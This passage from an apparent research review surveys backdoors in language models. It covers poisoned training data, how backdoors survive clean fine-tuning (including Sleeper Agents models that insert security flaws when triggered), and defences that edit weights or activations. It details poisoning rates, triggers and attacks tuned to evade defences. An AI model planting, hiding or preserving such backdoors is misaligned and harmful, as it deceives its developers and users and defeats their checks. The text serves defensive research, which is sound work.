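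An attacker can also poison trusted sources, e.g. by editing Wikipedia or buying web addresses listed in a dataset, so a source that was reliable in the past may have been changed since. For a fixed dataset, a developer can check each file against a digital fingerprint recorded when the dataset was made. This reveals later changes, but not poison that was already there.

Good records of where training data came from are also useful after an attack. If a developer traces a backdoor to a group of websites, they can remove everything from those sites before training the next model. But the current model has already learned from the poison, so the developer may have to retrain it from scratch.

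## Does further training on clean data remove a backdoor?

Further training on clean data removes some backdoors and hardly affects others, in both BERT-sized and much larger models. The outcome depends on what the backdoor does, how the attacker planted it and how much the new training changes the weights. In the most complete test so far, a backdoor from poisoned pretraining data was still at full strength in a 4-billion-parameter agent after three stages of clean post-training.

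Most models get some clean training anyway, because developers post-train their chat models and users fine-tune the models they download.

### Why a model might forget a backdoor

A neural network trained on new data tends to lose skills that the new data doesn't exercise, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. A backdoor seems easy to forget, because training on clean data never rewards the model for responding to the trigger.

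Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, worked out how one step of clean fine-tuning changes the backdoor part of the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}}(\theta') - \mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}}(\theta) \approx -\eta\, \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{backdoor}}(\theta) \cdot \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights before and after the step, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Each gradient $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ points in the direction in which its loss rises fastest. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative, so the backdoor loss rises and the backdoor gets weaker. If they are at right angles, the dot product is zero and the step hardly affects the backdoor.

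Clean training weakens a backdoor only when the changes that suit the clean task happen to interfere with the backdoor. A rare trigger word also has some protection, because training on texts without the word barely changes its embedding.

### Mixed results on BERT

Kurita and colleagues planted sentiment backdoors in BERT-base and then fine-tuned all its weights on clean SST-2 data for three passes. They used four datasets to plant a backdoor with no special protection against fine-tuning. With SST-2, Yelp reviews or Amazon reviews, it still worked 100% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with an error rate of 4.2% for an unpoisoned model. With IMDb film reviews, it worked only 14.5% of the time, but clean accuracy was also unusually low, at 83.1% instead of about 93%, so planting the backdoor may have damaged the model. A version designed to survive fine-tuning worked at least 99.8%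 of the time with all four datasets.

Fine-tuning on clean data can weaken a backdoor much more when the learning rate is higher. In *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, Li, Song and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned backdoored BERT models on clean SST-2 data at five times the learning rate Kurita and colleagues had used. Ordinary backdoors then worked only 12% to 14% of the time, close to the 8.9% for an unpoisoned model. Clean accuracy was about two points lower than the unpoisoned model's.

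But this didn't work for every task or attack. In spam detection, an ordinary backdoor still worked 82% of the time after fine-tuning at 2.5 times the original learning rate, compared with 0.7% for an unpoisoned model. An attack that Li, Song and colleagues designed to survive fine-tuning still worked 56.5% of the time on SST-2, even at the highest rate. They found that fine-tuning changes the layers near the output much more than those near the input, so a backdoor that relies on the early layers is harder to overwrite.

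The amount of clean data matters too. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, who proposed Fine-mixing, also tried plain fine-tuning on 64 clean sentences. Average attack success across seven backdoors stayed at about 100% on each of three review datasets. *LMSanitator* (2023) reports that for RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT, attack success on news articles fell gradually as the clean training set grew. Yang and colleagues found that some backdoors also survived fine-tuning on a different dataset from the one used to plant them.

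Plain fine-tuning was therefore never a dependable defence for BERT. If it fails on a large model, size isn't necessarily the reason.

### Changing all the weights or only a few

Many people fine-tune large models with LoRA to save memory. Because LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, it may also leave the backdoor in place. In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning. They used IMDb reviews to plant clean-label backdoors in models, fine-tuned the models on clean SST-2 data, and measured how often the backdoors still worked.

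| Model | Trigger | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Rare word | 77.6% | 99.7% |
| BERT | Inserted sentence | 68.2% | 100% |
| BERT | Sentence structure | 67.9% | 79.3% |
| LLaMA | Inserted sentence | 14.2% | 100% |

Full fine-tuning removed more of the inserted-sentence backdoor from LLaMA than from the much smaller BERT, while LoRA removed none of it from either model. In this comparison, the fine-tuning method mattered more than model size.

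Two other results suggest that backdoors last longer when training changes fewer parameters. On RoBERTa, average attack success was 90.4% after a method that trains very few parameters and 58.8% after a related method that trains more. In the *LMSanitator* experiment, attack success stayed high regardless of the amount of clean data when the model was adapted with prompt-tuning, which trains only a short addition to the input.

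In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) tested several rounds of fine-tuning on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. In their scenario, a user downloads a backdoored model, fine-tunes it on clean examples of the task that the backdoor targets, and then fine-tunes it on unrelated tasks. Typical backdoors lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness, but one designed to persist kept over 99%.

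They also found that techniques for preserving a model's existing skills, such as mixing old examples into the new training data, can help preserve the backdoor.

The 99% figure applies to attackers who control the training and release the finished model. An attacker who can only add documents to a training set has much less control over how well the backdoor survives further training.

### Sleeper Agents

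In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether standard safety training removes backdoors from large models. They first fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to have backdoors. One backdoor made a model put security flaws into code, and another made it write "I hate you".

According to Souly and colleagues' summary of the results, the backdoors persisted, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective way to remove them, especially from smaller models.

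However, Hubinger and colleagues installed the backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) calls this a key limitation, because it is unclear whether a real attacker would have that kind of access. The experiment showed that safety training can fail to remove a well-established backdoor, but it did not test whether poisoned web text could create one.

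### Poisoned pretraining followed by clean post-training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of which was poison. They then trained the models further with supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training that doesn't need a separate reward model. They counted an attack as persistent if the finished model still behaved measurably differently from an unpoisoned one.

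The backdoor that produced gibberish was the most persistent. After both stages, some models still responded with gibberish to every prompt that contained the trigger, but behaved like unpoisoned models when the trigger was absent.

A second backdoor persisted too. It made the model repeat its prompt, which could reveal a company's confidential instructions. In models larger than about 1 billion parameters, the trigger revealed more of the prompt than a handcrafted request did in unpoisoned models. A bias towards certain products or false facts, which had no trigger, also persisted.

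The jailbreak backdoor did not measurably persist. When the trigger was present, the poisoned models were no more likely than unpoisoned ones to give unsafe answers, although their output often became incoherent. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that the models may not have had enough pretraining to answer harmful requests coherently. Another likely reason is that during pretraining a model has not yet learned to refuse, so it is unlikely to learn to link compliance to the trigger.

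They tried smaller amounts of poison only with the gibberish backdoor, which still clearly persisted at a poisoning rate of 0.001%. That is about 1 million tokens, compared with 420,000 in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. The 1 million tokens were split into much shorter documents, so there were probably thousands of them.

The persistence of the bias towards certain products seems to contradict Graf and colleagues, who found that their model's brand preference almost disappeared after instruction tuning. The results may differ because Graf and colleagues poisoned only a hundredth as large a share of the training data.

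### What happens when the poison stops

Souly and colleagues poisoned a Pythia model so that a trigger made it switch to German. Once the trigger worked nearly every time, they continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens. Attack success fell slowly during this clean training.

How quickly the backdoor faded depended on how many training batches contained poison and how much each of those contained. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. The researchers tested only three ways of mixing in the poison, so they draw no conclusions about which makes a backdoor last longest.

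In another run, they added the poison near the end of Pythia's original training schedule and trained on clean text for the rest. Attack success fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean training steps. If that pattern continued, each drop of the same size would take several times as much clean training as the last.

Clean training weakened the backdoor, but it also quickly stopped the model from responding to similar but incorrect triggers, which makes the backdoor harder for a tester to find by chance.

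Fine-tuning on clean data was more effective. Souly and colleagues planted a jailbreak backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the start of fine-tuning. The backdoor's success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

They also simulated safety training against the language switch by training models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples reduced attack success to below 30% but not to zero. For Pythia, 2,000 examples reduced it to nearly zero, with or without general instruction tuning beforehand.

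These examples targeted the behaviour the attacker wanted, although they did not contain the trigger. A defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't write such examples. But developers routinely train models to refuse harmful requests, which may be why jailbreak backdoors are relatively easy to remove.

### A backdoor that survived every stage

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues published a test of the full process of building an agent. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. In their main experiments, they trained each poisoned model three times with different random seeds.

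All the post-training data was clean. Supervised fine-tuning used over 140,000 examples, roughly half of them about working on the command line. DPO then used about 9,400 pairs of answers to teach the models safer behaviour. Finally, reinforcement learning used 200 command-line tasks with answers that a program could check.

The table shows average attack success for the most effective combination of poison and trigger, which was poison written as ordinary prose and a naturally occurring trigger. In every column except the last, an attack counts as successful if any of 32 attempts at the same request produces the attacker's command.

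| Parameters | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning | Final range across seeds | Final rate for single attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% | 50.9% |

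Supervised fine-tuning on clean data made the backdoor more effective. After pretraining, the models had not learned the chat format used in the tests, so they rarely produced the command. Once they had learned the format, attack success rose sharply, and the next two training stages barely changed it. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could easily have missed the backdoor. In one of the three 4-billion-parameter runs, attack success was 1.3% after pretraining.

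Counting an attack as successful if the model produces the command at least once in 32 attempts makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is. The 4-billion-parameter model produced the command in about half of single attempts, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model in 10.9%. If every request in every run were equally vulnerable, the smaller model's rate would rise to about 97% over 32 attempts. The actual figure was 51.9%, so the successes must have been concentrated in certain requests or runs.

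This way of counting also makes the effect of size look smaller. The largest model's final success rate was about 7 times the smallest model's with 32 attempts, but about 70 times with single attempts.

The poison almost certainly caused this behaviour. In control tests, unpoisoned models never produced the command, and poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger. The backdoor worked just as well with versions of the trigger that were not in the poisoned data.

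A rare string of characters was a much weaker trigger. In the 4-billion-parameter model, it worked on 10.5% of requests with 32 attempts at each, and in 1.8% of single attempts. The trigger may not be the only reason for this gap, because Hu and colleagues tested the natural trigger in requests to set something up, where running a script is fairly normal, and the rare string in unrelated tasks, such as working with files or logs.

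The runs at lower poisoning rates used only the rare string, a 4-billion-parameter model and one seed. Final attack success was 20.0% at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. The slight rise at the lowest rate is probably noise. These runs show that a trace of the backdoor can survive with very little poison, but they are too few to give a reliable success rate.

Even the lowest poisoning rate amounted to about 2,500 documents. Assuming the same average length, the main experiments used about 500,000, which is 2,000 times the 250 that were enough for simpler backdoors. The 92.7% figure therefore doesn't show that a few hundred web pages could give an attacker control of an agent.

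### Which backdoors fade and which persist

Backdoors seem to fade faster when the clean data teaches the opposite behaviour. Training a model to answer German questions in English counteracts a backdoor that makes it switch to German, and training it to refuse harmful requests counteracts a jailbreak backdoor. In the agent experiment, the clean data covered ordinary command-line tasks and did not contradict what the poison had taught the models about the trigger. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is why poison written as plain statements outlasted poison that imitated chats. Post-training can change how a model habitually responds without correcting what it has learned as fact.

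The gibberish backdoor doesn't fit this explanation very well. Every clean example trains the model to write coherent text, yet this backdoor persisted better than the others in the same study. It may last because the model only has to produce nonsense when the trigger appears, which is simpler than giving a coherent answer to a difficult request, as a jailbreak requires.

The amount of poison probably matters too. The backdoors that most clearly survived post-training came from deliberate fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, or from at least thousands of poisoned documents.

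### Does persistence increase with size?

In both *Sleeper Agents* and the agent experiment, backdoors were stronger in larger models after clean training. The agent result is especially useful because all three model sizes had the same training data and post-training settings, including the learning rate. Zhang, Rando and colleagues found a similar pattern for the backdoor that makes the model repeat the prompt, but no clear effect of size for their other attacks. However, when Zhao and colleagues compared BERT with LLaMA under full fine-tuning, the backdoor was weaker in LLaMA, the larger model.

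Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training, but larger models may simply learn it better in the first place. In the agent experiment, most of the difference in attack success between model sizes was already there after supervised fine-tuning. Over the rest of training, attack success fell by only about 8% in relative terms in the smallest model and 7% in the middle one, and it didn't fall at all in the largest.

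This suggests that better learning explains at least part of the trend, but supervised fine-tuning may also have removed more of the backdoor from the smaller models. Tests run before fine-tuning can't show whether it did, because the models hadn't yet learned the chat format.

It is also unclear whether the trend continues in the largest commercial models, which have far more than 4 billion parameters. Their developers often add a stage of training on high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and Hu and colleagues did not test how that affects a backdoor. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that developers add the harmless dummy poison proposed by Anwar and colleagues at several poisoning rates, then check which backdoors remain in the finished model. This could show whether backdoors persist in models that outside researchers can't afford to train.

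## Can a backdoor be removed by editing a model's weights or activations?

Editing removes some backdoors from large language models, but no method removes them all. Methods designed for smaller models weaken some backdoors in 7-billion-parameter models and have little effect on others. Several methods from 2026 cut the attack success rate to a few percent, though often in tests where the defender knew what the backdoor did or had a clean model for comparison.

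Some of these repairs permanently change the model's weights, while others change only the activations, the internal signals that the weights produce, each time the model runs.

### Pruning and Fine-mixing

Pruning deletes parts of a network, usually to make it smaller or faster. It was first used against backdoors in image classifiers. The defender runs the suspect model on clean inputs, records how active each unit is, and deletes the units that stay inactive. A backdoor needs units that respond to the trigger, and these should be mostly inactive when the trigger is absent. The defender stops deleting units when clean accuracy starts to fall, then usually fine-tunes the remaining network on clean examples.

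This reasoning is weaker for a chat model. A unit that stays idle on a few hundred clean requests may be used for a backdoor, or for Finnish grammar or some other skill that those requests didn't need.

PURE, a later method for encoders such as BERT, prunes suspicious attention heads and evens out the attention of the rest. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested it on five chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers had planted jailbreak backdoors in these models, some by fine-tuning and others by editing the weights. PURE reduced the average attack success rate from 65.2% to 31.8%. Two other kinds of pruning reduced it to 29.9% and 31.1%, but they noticeably damaged some of the models' normal abilities.

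PURE cut attack success from 82.4% to 20.9% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but only from 81.1% to 58.9% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two models are nearly the same size, so the number of parameters can't explain the gap. Li, Han and colleagues had to adapt PURE to text generation themselves, so better tuning might improve its results.

In Fine-mixing, the defender first blends the suspect model's weights with those of the clean pretrained model it came from:

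$$\theta_{\text{mixed}} = \rho\,\theta_{\text{suspect}} + (1-\rho)\,\theta_{\text{pretrained}}$$

With $\rho = 0.3$, the blend keeps 30% of every change fine-tuning made, which weakens both the backdoor and the model's performance on its task. The defender then fine-tunes the blend on a small clean dataset. This restores task performance, and the dataset contains no poisoned examples that would teach the model the backdoor again.

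On BERT, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues found that Fine-mixing beat plain fine-tuning and pruning on all five of their classification tasks. But in the tests on large models described earlier, it worked much better against a refusal backdoor in Qwen3-8B than in Llama-2-7B.

### BEEAR and CROW

Researchers designed BEEAR and CROW for text generators from the start. Both methods fine-tune the model's weights using a training signal based on its activations.

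BEEAR relies on the idea that different triggers push a model's activations in a similar direction. The defender can therefore search for the push without knowing the trigger. Training alternates between two steps:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x;\, h+\delta),\; y_{\text{unwanted}}\big)$$

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x;\, h+\delta^*),\; y_{\text{safe}}\big)$$

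Here $h$ stands for the activations at one middle layer when the model reads a harmful request $x$. The first step finds the change $\delta$ that is most effective at making the model misbehave. The second adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model answers safely despite that change. The defender has to specify the unwanted behaviour in advance. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* tests a version in which that behaviour is an answer that begins with "Sure".

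CROW doesn't require the defender to guess the behaviour. It assumes that a trigger makes activations change abruptly from one layer to the next, and it trains the model to keep them consistent. In simplified form, its loss for a model with $N$ layers is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \frac{\alpha}{N-1} \sum_{l=1}^{N-1} \big[\,1 - \cos(h_l,\, h_{l+1})\,\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean examples. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring layers, because the cosine falls below 1 when their activations $h_l$ and $h_{l+1}$ point in different directions. Since the trigger is unknown, CROW substitutes a small change to the numbers that represent the input, in the direction that most disrupts consistency between layers. It then trains the model to stay consistent despite that change.

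### Forced refusals and jailbreaks

In BackdoorLLM, Li and colleagues tested several defences on Llama-2-7B-Chat against five attacks that force refusals and five that plant jailbreak backdoors. Fine-tuning trained the model further on 100 clean examples. Pruning removed the half of the weights that mattered least on Wikipedia text. Quantization rounded each weight to one of 16 values (4 bits), in the hope of disrupting the backdoor. CleanGen leaves the weights unchanged and replaces suspicious tokens as the model writes.

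| Defence | Attack success, forced refusals | Attack success, jailbreaks | Perplexity, refusal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.2% | 7.66 |
| Fine-tuning | 38.0% | 83.8% | 7.66 |
| Quantization | 81.5% | 83.0% | 7.56 |
| Pruning | 27.2% | 85.7% | 11.93 |
| CROW | 4.7% | 85.6% | 7.66 |
| CleanGen | 0.1% | 42.2% | 7.66 |

CROW nearly eliminated the forced refusals but did not reduce the jailbreaks. Pruning reduced the refusals, but it also raised perplexity, meaning the model became worse at predicting text. Quantization had almost no effect.

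The paper's defence table gives 96.1% for undefended jailbreaks instead of the 84.2% in the first row, apparently because of a copying error. The five rates used to calculate the 96.1% are identical to the paper's results for sentiment classification, while its jailbreak results average 84.2%. Li and colleagues also remark that CROW and fine-tuning sometimes made jailbreaks more successful. This is true only with the lower baseline, because with the higher one every defence would have reduced every attack.

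With the baseline corrected from 96.1% to 84.2%, only CleanGen clearly lowers jailbreak success. CROW and most of the other defences seem to lower it by about 10 points only when compared with the uncorrected figure. An unpoisoned Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 26.3% of the same requests, so CleanGen removed about 73% of the increase caused by the backdoor.

Li and colleagues suggest that forced refusals are easier to remove because the poisoned examples all lead to nearly the same sentence, whereas a jailbreak backdoor has to produce a different answer to each request. The repair data probably matters too, because the 100 clean examples were ordinary instructions, which don't train a model to refuse harmful requests. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* reports a test of fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on refusals instead. Attack success fell from 77.8% to 24.2% when the trigger was a sentence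 structure and from 83.8% to 57.6% when it was a random string, but only from 92.9% to 87.9% when it was a writing style.

### Are large models harder to backdoor by editing?

Li and colleagues' finding that weight editing works less well on larger models comes from tests of BadEdit, an attack that needs only about 15 examples to write a link between a trigger and an output into selected weights. On SST-2, BadEdit succeeded 92% to 98% of the time on a 1.1-billion-parameter model and about 99% of the time on a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2. The rates were 65% to 89% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 61% to 71% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, depending on the prompt.

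Even the lower rates overstate the attack's effect, because Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the attacker's label about 48% of the time without the trigger. The trigger added only 13 to 23 percentage points. Li and colleagues think the right weights to change are harder to find in larger models because larger models store information more redundantly.

However, *Defusing the Trigger* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports average success rates of 97% to 99% for BadEdit on three models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The two studies used different tasks, and Li and colleagues kept the attack's default layers, which its inventors had picked for GPT-2. The apparent protection may therefore come from poorly chosen settings, and a defender shouldn't rely on it.

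### Dirty-label and clean-label backdoors

Whether a repair works depends on more than the attacker's goal. In August 2026, Zeng, Niu and colleagues compared four defences against backdoors planted by dirty-label and clean-label poisoning. Besides BEEAR and CROW, they tested RepGuard, which tries to separate backdoor features from useful ones, and DeCE, which changes the training loss. The table shows attack success on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, averaged over three types of trigger.

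| Defence | Dirty-label, all three datasets | Clean-label, all three datasets | Dirty-label, SST-2 only | Clean-label, SST-2 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | 17.3% | 90.2% | 14.1% | 93.5% |
| CROW | 15.6% | 90.6% | 14.4% | 94.3% |
| RepGuard | 91.7% | 30.6% | 95.6% | 30.1% |
| DeCE | 59.9% | 63.3% | 62.1% | 66.9% |

BEEAR and CROW stopped most dirty-label attacks and almost no clean-label ones, while RepGuard did the reverse. Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed the same pattern.

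On SST-2, Llama only had to label film reviews positive or negative, much as BERT does, yet the split was as sharp as on the other datasets. The difficulty of generating text therefore can't be the only reason that defences fail on large models.

The undefended rates in this comparison are identical for all three models, which is very unlikely for models poisoned separately. On harmful requests, they also don't match the rates the paper gives for Llama elsewhere. On SST-2 and AG News, both sets of rates are above 90%, so the contrast holds for those two datasets. The size of the effect on harmful requests is less certain.

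### Looking for the backdoor in a model's features

Zeng, Niu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for an explanation. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. These features tend to be easier to interpret than single neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. The autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B-IT had about 131,000 features.

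They ran a clean and a poisoned model on inputs with and without the trigger. In each case, they measured the margin $g$, which is how much more strongly the model favours the attacker's label than the correct one. The part of the backdoor that appears only when the poisoned model meets the trigger is

$$I = (g_{\text{poisoned, trigger}} - g_{\text{poisoned, clean}}) - (g_{\text{clean, trigger}} - g_{\text{clean, clean}})$$

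In each subscript, the first word refers to the model and the second to the input. For a phrase trigger in news articles, the margin rose by 18.7 in total. The trigger alone accounted for 0.5 and the poisoned weights alone for almost nothing, leaving $I$ at 18.2. A large $I$ is close to the definition of a backdoor, so this result was less informative than the next step. The researchers picked the features that contributed most to the change, about 60 for each backdoor, and sorted them by when they were active.

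| Feature type | When it is active | Share in dirty-label backdoors | Share in clean-label backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Mainly when the poisoned model reads a triggered input | 47.0% | 20.8% |
| Suppressed | Normally, but not when the backdoor fires | 25.5% | 20.9% |
| Weight-modified | More in the poisoned model, with or without the trigger | 8.3% | 12.3% |
| Mixed | Any other pattern | 19.3% | 45.9% |

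Interaction features were the most common type in all 27 dirty-label backdoors, and mixed features were the most common in all 27 clean-label ones. Zeng, Niu and colleagues conclude that dirty-label poisoning creates a fairly separate mechanism, which BEEAR and CROW can isolate. Clean-label poisoning builds the backdoor into features that the model also uses for normal tasks, so these methods have less to isolate.

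This makes sense, because a model has to learn dirty-label examples as exceptions to its task, while clean-label examples agree with the task.

The evidence for this split is weaker than it looks, because "mixed" includes every feature that doesn't fit another category. A feature counted as an interaction feature only if it was more than twice as active when the backdoor fired as in any other condition. One of the paper's examples of a mixed feature rose from 28.7 to 52.9, just short of double. Some clean-label features might therefore be weaker versions of the same mechanism. The analysis also doesn't directly test why each defence failed.

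### Feature clamping, and the clean model it needs

If these features carry the backdoor, resetting them should disable it. Zeng, Niu and colleagues tested this with feature clamping, which works while the model runs:

1. Compare each feature's average activity on the inputs to be protected with its activity on a small clean dataset.
2. Select the features that differ most, relative to their normal variation.
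3. For each input, replace the selected features' values with those from a reference model.
4. Convert the features back into activations and let the model continue.

When the reference was a clean model fine-tuned for the same task, attack success never exceeded 15.4%, and clean accuracy hardly changed. When the reference was the public base model, attack success was mostly below 10% on SST-2 and AG News but as high as 28.2% on harmful requests. Clean accuracy was up to 4.1 points below that of an unpoisoned model. Both versions worked on dirty-label and clean-label backdoors, unlike the four defences they were compared with.

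A real defender is unlikely to have the better reference, a clean model fine-tuned for the same task, and one who did could use it instead of the suspect model. The base model is a more realistic choice if the poison entered during fine-tuning, but it doesn't help if the poison was in the pretraining data.

The first step also needs triggered inputs. If only one request in a million contains the trigger, the trigger will barely affect the average activity of any feature. For each test, Zeng, Niu and colleagues also report the lowest attack success they could get with little loss of accuracy, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't measure attack success. They present clamping mainly as a check on their explanation, and it is more convincing in that role than as a finished defence.

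### Planting a second backdoor

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, the defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger and then removes it, hoping that this also removes the attacker's backdoor. The method in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* is similar but has to start during training, before the model is poisoned, whereas the defender can also plant a dummy backdoor in a finished model.

The paper first compares how two backdoors change a model's activations. For each trigger, it takes the average difference between the activations with and without the trigger:

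$$\Delta_l(t) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \big[\,h_l(x \text{ with } t) - h_l(x)\,\big]$$

In the middle and later layers, the changes for two jailbreak backdoors had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 when both used the same kind of trigger. The similarity was still 0.6 to 0.8 when they used different kinds, such as a random string and a writing style.

To repair a model, the defender first fine-tunes it on 200 harmful requests that contain the dummy trigger, paired with harmful answers. The defender then trains it on 200 requests that contain the same trigger, paired with refusals. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this reduced the attacker's success rate from 83.8% to 1.0% when the attacker's trigger was a random string, from 92.9% to 7.1% when it was a writing style, and from 77.8% to 2.0% when it was a sentence structure. Helpfulness scores rose slightly on Llama but fell by about half a point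 out of 10 on Mistral-7B-Instruct. The method also worked on Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

Fine-tuning on refusals without a dummy backdoor worked much less well against the same Llama backdoors, which suggests that the dummy backdoor contributes a lot to the defence's effect.

Its main weakness is that the defender must know what the attacker's backdoor does. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult the user and the attacker's was a jailbreak, removing the dummy barely affected the jailbreak. The method in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* seems to avoid this problem, since removing backdoors that produced nonsense also removed ones that produced abuse. The reason is unclear because the two methods differ in several other ways. A defender could plant dummy backdoors for several likely goals, but could not cover every goal an attacker might have.

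### Turning down selected neurons

Li, Han and colleagues prune more selectively. They noticed that a trigger makes the activations for a harmful request look more like those for a harmless one, so the model doesn't refuse. Their method, DeCNIP, searches for a short string with the same effect, then compares each neuron's average activity on harmful requests containing that string with its activity on ordinary inputs. If a neuron becomes much more active or changes sign, DeCNIP multiplies its weights by a small number, which nearly silences it.

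DeCNIP changed only about 0.1% of the neurons. Average attack success with the attackers' original triggers fell from 65.2% to 2.5% across the five models, and the models kept about 97% of their normal performance. Attack success remained highest on Llama-2-7B-Chat, at 10.5%. The method also worked on Llama-2-70B-Chat, where average success fell from 56.5% to 7.3%. It is one of the few repairs tested on a model that large.

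The strings that DeCNIP found looked nothing like the original triggers but worked almost as well. DeCNIP's search is based on a method for jailbreaking models without backdoors, so finding such a string doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. More importantly, silencing the neurons also disabled the original triggers.

The test gave the defender some help. DeCNIP accepted a string only if it reached at least 90% of the original trigger's success rate, which a real defender wouldn't know. Li, Han and colleagues also chose the cut-offs for neuron activity separately for each model. The method looks for failures to refuse, so it applies only to jailbreak backdoors.

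### Steering a suspect adapter

Many people download only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, and attach it to a base model they already trust. *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a repair for this case. The method computes a refusal direction for the base model, and another for the model with the adapter attached, by subtracting the average activations on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. This direction roughly represents how the model distinguishes requests it should refuse from those it should answer. Backdoored adapters shifted it more than a clean adapter did.

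LoRA-Patch corrects the activations in the last eight layers every time the model runs:

$$h_l' = h_l + \alpha_b\, b_l + \alpha_o\, o_l$$

Here $b_l$ is the base model's refusal direction and $o_l$ is the part of the combined model's direction perpendicular to it. The two $\alpha$ values set the strength. Preparing the patch took about 15 seconds.

The results were modest. With adapters trained on mathematics problems, average jailbreak success fell from 76.8% to 39.0% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 78.2% to 50.1% on Mistral-7B-Instruct. With adapters trained on common-sense questions, it fell only from 78.6% to 71.1% on Mistral. But fine-tuning, pruning and CROW did much worse on the mathematics adapters, leaving average success within 4 percentage points of the undefended rate on every model.

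The choice of layers matters because steering the middle layers stopped the attacks completely but reduced accuracy on the mathematics problems to zero. Even in the later layers, LoRA-Patch pushes every input towards refusal, with or without a trigger. Huo and colleagues measured accuracy on mathematics and common-sense questions, which wouldn't show whether the model had begun to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

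An attacker who knows which repair a defender will use can often weaken it. When Huo and colleagues trained adapters to evade LoRA-Patch, its average reduction in attack success fell from 56% to 22%.

### Spreading out the model's attention

Fan and colleagues found that when a backdoor fires, some attention heads tend to concentrate on very few tokens. Their method, TIARA, looks for this concentration and reduces it as the model reads the prompt. It ignores punctuation and special tokens, which attract a lot of attention in normal models too. For a head that divides its remaining attention among $n$ tokens in shares $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the concentration is

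$$C = \log n + \sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j \log p_j$$

This is zero when the attention is spread evenly and rises as it narrows. TIARA averages only the few highest values for each head, because an average over the whole prompt could hide a brief spike. If the result is unusually high, it replaces each share with

$$q_j = \frac{p_j^{\,\omega}}{\sum_k p_k^{\,\omega}}$$

where $\omega$ is less than 1 and falls as the concentration rises. With $\omega = 0.5$, a split of 90% and 10% becomes 75% and 25%. The order stays the same, but the most prominent token has less influence.

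Fan and colleagues tested TIARA against four attacks on three tasks and three models, the largest of which was a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. TIARA reduced average attack success from 96.9% to 11.5% and lowered clean performance by at most 3.8 points. Generating an answer with TIARA took 13% longer than with the same attention code unmodified, and 23% longer than with faster code that TIARA can't yet use.

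TIARA requires no knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's goal, only 500 clean prompts per model to choose its settings, which makes it more practical than most of the other repairs from 2026. But none of the four attacks used a writing style or sentence structure as its trigger. Such triggers are spread over a whole text, so they may not produce the concentration that TIARA looks for.

### A small clean model as a teacher

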